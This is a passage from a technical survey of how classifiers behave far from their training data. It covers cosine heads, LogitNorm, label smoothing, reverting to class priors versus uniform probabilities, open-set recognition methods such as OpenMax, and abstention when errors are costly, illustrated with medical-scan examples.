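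A cosine head does not revert to the class priors despite its cap, because its output does not depend on the length of the feature vector. The same is true of the cosine-distance version of harmonic loss. As an input moves outwards along a ray in a ReLU network, the direction of its feature vector normally settles, so the probabilities settle too. If that direction matches a class's weight vector, the probability of that class settles at the cap. For ten classes and s = 6.1, it would then stay at 99% however far the input moved.

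Ignoring the length of feature vectors also discards information that could lower confidence near the data. Wang and colleagues note that without normalisation, easy examples get much longer vectors than hard ones. Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images also tend to have shorter vectors, as did Kang and colleagues. A cosine head treats vectors of length 0.01 and 10 identically if they point in the same direction, so it can detect an unfamiliar image only by the direction of its vector.

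### Normalising scores or softening labels during training

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces LogitNorm. During training, the loss divides the class score vector by its length and by a temperature τ before applying softmax, so lengthening the vector cannot lower the loss. At test time, the network applies ordinary softmax to the unnormalised scores.

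This loss also has a floor. For ten classes and τ = 1, Wei and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.80. The true minimum is 1.42, because the loss could reach 0.80 only if one score were 1 and the other nine were −1, which is impossible for a score vector of length 1. Wei and colleagues say that a high floor makes training difficult, and they use τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which makes the floor negligible.

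LogitNorm greatly improved OOD detection while barely reducing accuracy. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets fell from 0.495 to 0.157, while accuracy went from 94.75% to 94.69%. For CIFAR-100, the FPR@95 fell from 0.798 to 0.585. Although the loss ignores the length of the score vector, the length still separated familiar from unfamiliar images. With ordinary training, the average length was 12.8 on CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 on house numbers. With LogitNorm, the averages were 1.48 and 0.49. Penalising long score vectors instead also shortened them, but the averages were 1.90 and 1.74, and detection was worse than with ordinary training.

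However, the short score vectors make the network poorly calibrated. With ten classes, a score vector of length 1.48 cannot give any class a probability above 0.35, although the network is right about 95% of the time. The expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 67%, compared with 3.2% after ordinary training. Temperature scaling on held-out data reduced these errors to 0.41% and 0.66%, respectively.

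LogitNorm does not change the far-field value, because Hein and colleagues' theorem still applies to the final classifier. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two types of feature collapse in networks trained with LogitNorm and proposes a modified loss to prevent them.

Label smoothing limits confidence by changing the labels. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. The loss is lowest when the network outputs these values, which requires the true class's score to exceed each of the others by 4.5. Larger gaps raise the loss, but only on the training examples. In a ReLU network, a gap of 4.5 near the data can still grow to about 450 a hundred times further out.

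## Class priors, uniform probabilities or abstention far from the data

Most heads that fall back to fixed probabilities can use either the class priors or 1/K for every class, because switching only requires changing constants. Vagel uses the priors, while certified certain uncertainty approaches uniform probabilities. The choice matters only when some classes are more common than others. A classifier could also abstain, because an unfamiliar input may belong to none of its classes.

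### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Suppose a classifier can learn nothing from certain inputs and gives them all the same probabilities p_i. If a share η_i of these inputs belongs to class i, the expected log loss is

−Σ η_i log p_i = H(η) + Σ η_i log(η_i/p_i)

The entropy H(η) does not depend on the prediction, and the last term is a KL divergence, which is zero only when p = η. The best prediction is therefore η, the true mix of labels among the unfamiliar inputs. This equals the class priors if the training set has the same mix.

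In an example training set, 99% of scans show healthy tissue and 1% show a tumour. If unfamiliar scans have the same mix, predicting the priors has an expected loss of 0.056, compared with 0.693 for uniform probabilities. If half of the unfamiliar scans show a tumour, perhaps because they come from a specialist clinic, the loss rises to 2.31 for the priors and stays at 0.693 for uniform probabilities. Predicting the priors has the lower loss as long as fewer than about 15% of the unfamiliar scans show a tumour.

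Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, call uniform probabilities an unproven assumption and derive that the probabilities should equal the class priors. They assume that OOD inputs are statistically independent of the labels of the known classes, so the probability of each class given such an input is its prior. Meinke and Hein start from almost the same premise, that OOD data typically have no relation to the task, but conclude that the probabilities should be uniform. When the classes are unequally frequent, that conclusion requires a reason to disregard the training frequencies, in addition to independence.

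One such reason is caution. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) considers a decision maker who knows only that the true distribution lies in some set. It shows that, under general conditions, predicting the distribution in the set with the highest entropy minimises the worst-case expected log loss. If the set contains every distribution over the K classes, that prediction is uniform. Its loss is ln K whatever the labels are, whereas predicting the priors in the example has a loss of 4.61 if every unfamiliar scan shows a tumour.

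Intermediate answers are also possible. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) applies the same principle to unlabelled data with known bounds on the class frequencies. If a hospital is sure that at most 5% of unfamiliar scans show a tumour, the highest-entropy distribution within that bound assigns 0.05 to tumour and 0.95 to no tumour. The table compares the expected losses.

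| Tumours among unfamiliar scans | Predicting 0.99 and 0.01 | Predicting 0.95 and 0.05 | Predicting 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.240 | 0.199 | 0.693 |
| 50% | 2.31 | 1.52 | 0.693 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 3.00 | 0.693 |

Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether to use worst-case reasoning, and warn that all minimax approaches have problems. One is that the uniform answer depends on how the designer divides the classes. With two classes, a tumour gets a probability of 0.5. If the designer splits healthy tissue into nine classes, one for each organ, a tumour gets 0.1, although the scans have not changed. Class priors do not have this problem, because the priors of the nine healthy classes still add up to 0.99, which leaves the tumour's at 0.01.

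The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss also depends on how the loss is measured. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) defines log loss relative to a reference measure M, as −ln(P/M). If M is the class priors, the loss for class i is −ln(p_i/π_i), which measures how much worse the prediction is than predicting the priors. Predicting the priors then gives zero loss for every label, while any other prediction puts at least one class below its prior and has a positive loss when that class is correct. The priors therefore now have the smallest worst-case loss.

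The choice therefore depends mainly on how far the designer trusts the training class frequencies to hold for unfamiliar inputs. The priors are a good default when a new scanner makes the scans look unfamiliar but the patient population is the same, though they may be a very bad one if the population has changed too.

### Why skewed priors hide outliers

When class priors are skewed, a confidence threshold misses unfamiliar inputs, even where reverting to those priors minimises the expected loss. In the example, a head that reverts completely to the priors still has a confidence of 0.99.

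Radial softmax mixes a classifier's probabilities, weighted by λ, with the class priors. The next table shows the results for three scans. The classifier alone gives tumour probabilities of 0.001 and 0.95 for the two familiar scans and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one.

| Scan | λ | Tumour probability | Confidence | KL divergence from the priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, healthy | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.007 |
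| Familiar, tumour | 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 4.11 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.001 |

Any confidence threshold that rejects the unfamiliar scan also rejects the familiar tumour. Distance from the priors easily separates the unfamiliar scan from the tumour, but hardly separates it from the healthy scan, because even a completely certain prediction of "healthy" differs from the priors by only 0.01. The head therefore has to output λ as well.

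Jiang and colleagues tested two corrections for unequal priors on ordinary softmax networks. One replaces confidence with the largest value of p_i − π_i, the difference between a class's predicted probability and its prior. The other multiplies an existing detection score by 1 − cos(p, π). Both corrected scores are zero when the output equals the priors. The experiments used a 101-layer residual network trained on a very uneven selection of ImageNet images and tested on four OOD datasets.

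| Detection score | Average AUROC before correction | Average AUROC after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, priors subtracted | 0.600 | 0.607 |
| Energy, multiplied by distance from the priors | 0.599 | 0.730 |
| ODIN, multiplied by distance from the priors | 0.607 | 0.777 |

Subtracting the priors barely helped, perhaps because with 1,000 classes even the largest prior is small compared with a typical confidence. Multiplying by the distance helped much more, but detection was still poor. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the corrected version of ODIN accepted 73% of the OOD images. With 1,000 classes, a confident prediction is far from the priors for most familiar images, so the experiment does not test the difficulty with the healthy scan.

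These corrections assume that predictions on OOD inputs approach the priors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) found that this holds only in part. The predicted classes depended on the class priors for OOD inputs that the detectors missed, but not for those they caught. Selection may explain some of the difference, since a detector that flags low confidence catches inputs with flat predictions and misses those whose predictions favour a common class.

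Unequal classes also affect distance-based measures of unfamiliarity. *MARVEL* (2026) points out that the features of rare classes tend to be sparse and biased towards the directions of common classes, which makes distances to them unstable. If λ depends on such distances, it could be too low for familiar examples of a rare class. In the example, that would pull a real tumour's probability down towards 0.01.

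### Inputs that belong to no known class

Both log-loss arguments assume that the input belongs to one of the K classes. If the scan shows a knee and the classifier's only classes are healthy and cancerous lungs, no label is correct and the log loss is undefined. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) makes this condition explicit by writing softmax's output as the probability of a class given both the input and the condition that it belongs to a known class. A probability of 0.99 for healthy lungs may be right under that condition and still mislead a doctor who doesn't know about it.

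Open-set recognition drops the condition. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, note that the ideal classifier would also have probabilities for the unknown classes, which they call "a distribution that we cannot model". The field therefore aims to reject inputs far from the known data, and it measures failure by open space risk. For one class, this is the fraction of the volume assigned to that class, within a large ball around the data, that lies in open space (the region far from known examples).

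Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, propose compact abating probability, in which the probability of class membership decreases as an input moves from known data into open space. An output layer whose K class probabilities sum to 1 cannot do this for every class at once, because at least one probability is always 1/K or more. Reverting to class priors falls especially far short of this requirement when the priors are skewed. If healthy tissue has a prior of 0.99, for example, its probability rises towards 0.99 as inputs move away from the tumour training examples, and the classifier assigns nearly all of open space to that class.

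Rudd and colleagues meet the requirement by not normalising the class probabilities. An input's match with a stored training example is exp(−(d/λ)^κ), where d is the distance between them and the positive parameters λ and κ are fitted separately for each example. The best match within a class gives that class's probability. If every class's probability is below a threshold, the output is "unknown". To choose the threshold, they leave out some known classes and treat them as unknown.

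OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, introduced as a replacement for softmax, adds an unknown class to a trained network without training on outliers. It works as follows:

1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training examples that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far those examples lie from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances.
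3. For a new input, use the fitted distribution to calculate F_i, the probability that the input is an outlier for class i. F_i rises from 0 to 1 with distance from the class average.
4. Multiply the scores of the α highest-ranked classes by w_i = 1 − F_i(α − r_i)/α, where r_i is the class's rank.
5. Add up the parts removed from the scores, Σ z_i(1 − w_i), to get the score of the unknown class, and apply softmax to all K + 1 scores.

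For example, suppose there are ten classes, α is 10, one class has a score of 10 and the others have scores of 0. If F is 0 for the top class, that class has a probability of 0.9995. At F = 0.5, its score drops to 5.5 and the unknown class has a score of 4.5, so their probabilities are 0.71 and 0.26. At F = 1, the unknown class has a probability of 0.999. OpenMax rejects an input if the unknown class ranks first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

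Bendale and Boult present a proof that OpenMax limits open space risk, but the formula can fail when scores are negative. Suppose the top score is 100, the other nine are −100, and every F_i is 1. The top class's score shrinks to 10, but the unknown class's score is 90 − 360 = −270, so the top class still gets nearly all the probability. This failure is probably less likely in their experiments, because the ten revised scores were the highest of 1,000 and so more likely to be positive. But softmax training does not fix the overall level of the scores, so positive scores are not guaranteed.

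The OpenMax experiments used AlexNet, an early image network, and 80,000 images: 50,000 from the ImageNet categories it was trained on, 15,000 from other categories, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but get high softmax confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best confidence threshold. It often failed to reject images from unknown classes that closely resembled known ones, such as another kind of shark. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) adds that OpenMax does not improve the network's features, so it can't recover information that the network has discarded.

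In *C2T-OpenMax*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapt OpenMax to identify WiFi devices by small irregularities in their signals. They argue that training examples classified correctly but with low confidence can shift the class averages and widen the region that OpenMax accepts. Their version leaves out examples with a probability of 0.8 or less and trains the features of each class to be more compact. In the test with the most unknown devices, it raised AUROC by 0.089 over OpenMax with the same data augmentation.

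A head built for prior reversion can also include an "unknown" class by outputting the weight 1 − λ separately, as heads with an extra class do, instead of dividing it among the known classes. The unfamiliar scan in the table would then get 0.005 for each known class and 0.99 for "unknown", and the familiar healthy scan would get 0.989 for "healthy", 0.001 for the other known class and 0.01 for "unknown". In radial softmax with floors that sum to 1, the known classes' shares are exp(c_i − |z_i|)/(S + 1), which fall to zero as the scores move away from their peaks.

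Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz prefer a graded output of this kind to a rule that rejects every input above some level of unfamiliarity. Such a rule allows no uncertainty on either side of its threshold, and it can reject an unusual input that the classifier could have classified easily. A classifier with an extra output for unfamiliar inputs can assign 0.4 to cow, 0.6 to camel and 0 to the extra output when a blurred picture shows one of the two animals. For a screwdriver, the same three values can be 0.1, 0 and 0.9.

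### Abstaining when errors are costly

Abstaining can also make sense when the input belongs to a known class but the classifier is likely to get it wrong. Kang and colleagues studied this case by rewarding a classifier with +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 5p − 4, so answering is better than abstaining only if p is above 0.8.

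One approach trains a network with squared error to predict the reward for each class and for abstaining, then chooses the option with the highest predicted reward. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −4, and abstaining 0. If the network ignores the input, its best prediction for class i is 5π_i − 4, where π_i is the prior probability of that class. With ten equally common classes, that is −3.5 for every class, compared with 0 for abstaining. Since networks tend to drift towards their best constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs, the reward predictor should abstain more often as inputs become less familiar. An ordinary cross-entropy classifier drifts towards the class priors instead, and has no option to abstain.

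On CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, the reward predictor abstained more as the distribution shift increased, while the standard classifier almost never abstained. Their average rewards were similar on familiar images, but the reward predictor's was increasingly higher as the images became less familiar. Its average reward was fairly close to that of a classifier that was calibrated on the out-of-distribution data and used the best confidence threshold.

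The comparison does not show that abstaining requires reward prediction. The standard classifier had no rule for abstaining, although the rewards alone imply that it should abstain when its confidence is below 0.8. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that reverted to the priors would have a confidence of 0.1, so it would also abstain under this rule. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available.

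Skewed priors can stop both approaches from abstaining far from the data. With 99% healthy scans, the default reward for answering "healthy" is 5 × 0.99 − 4 = 0.95, so a reward predictor that ignores the scan will answer "healthy" instead of abstaining. A confidence of 0.99 also passes the threshold of 0.8. Answering "healthy" is the right decision if unfamiliar scans have the same mix of labels as the training set and all errors carry the same penalty. If the penalty for a missed tumour is more than 99 times the reward for a correct answer, the expected reward for "healthy" becomes negative, and the default changes to abstaining.

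Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on multiple-choice questions with an added option to abstain. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among the four answers earned −1.75 on average. They varied only the reward for abstaining. As the questions became less familiar, the models guessed more often when that reward was −3 and abstained more often when it was 0.
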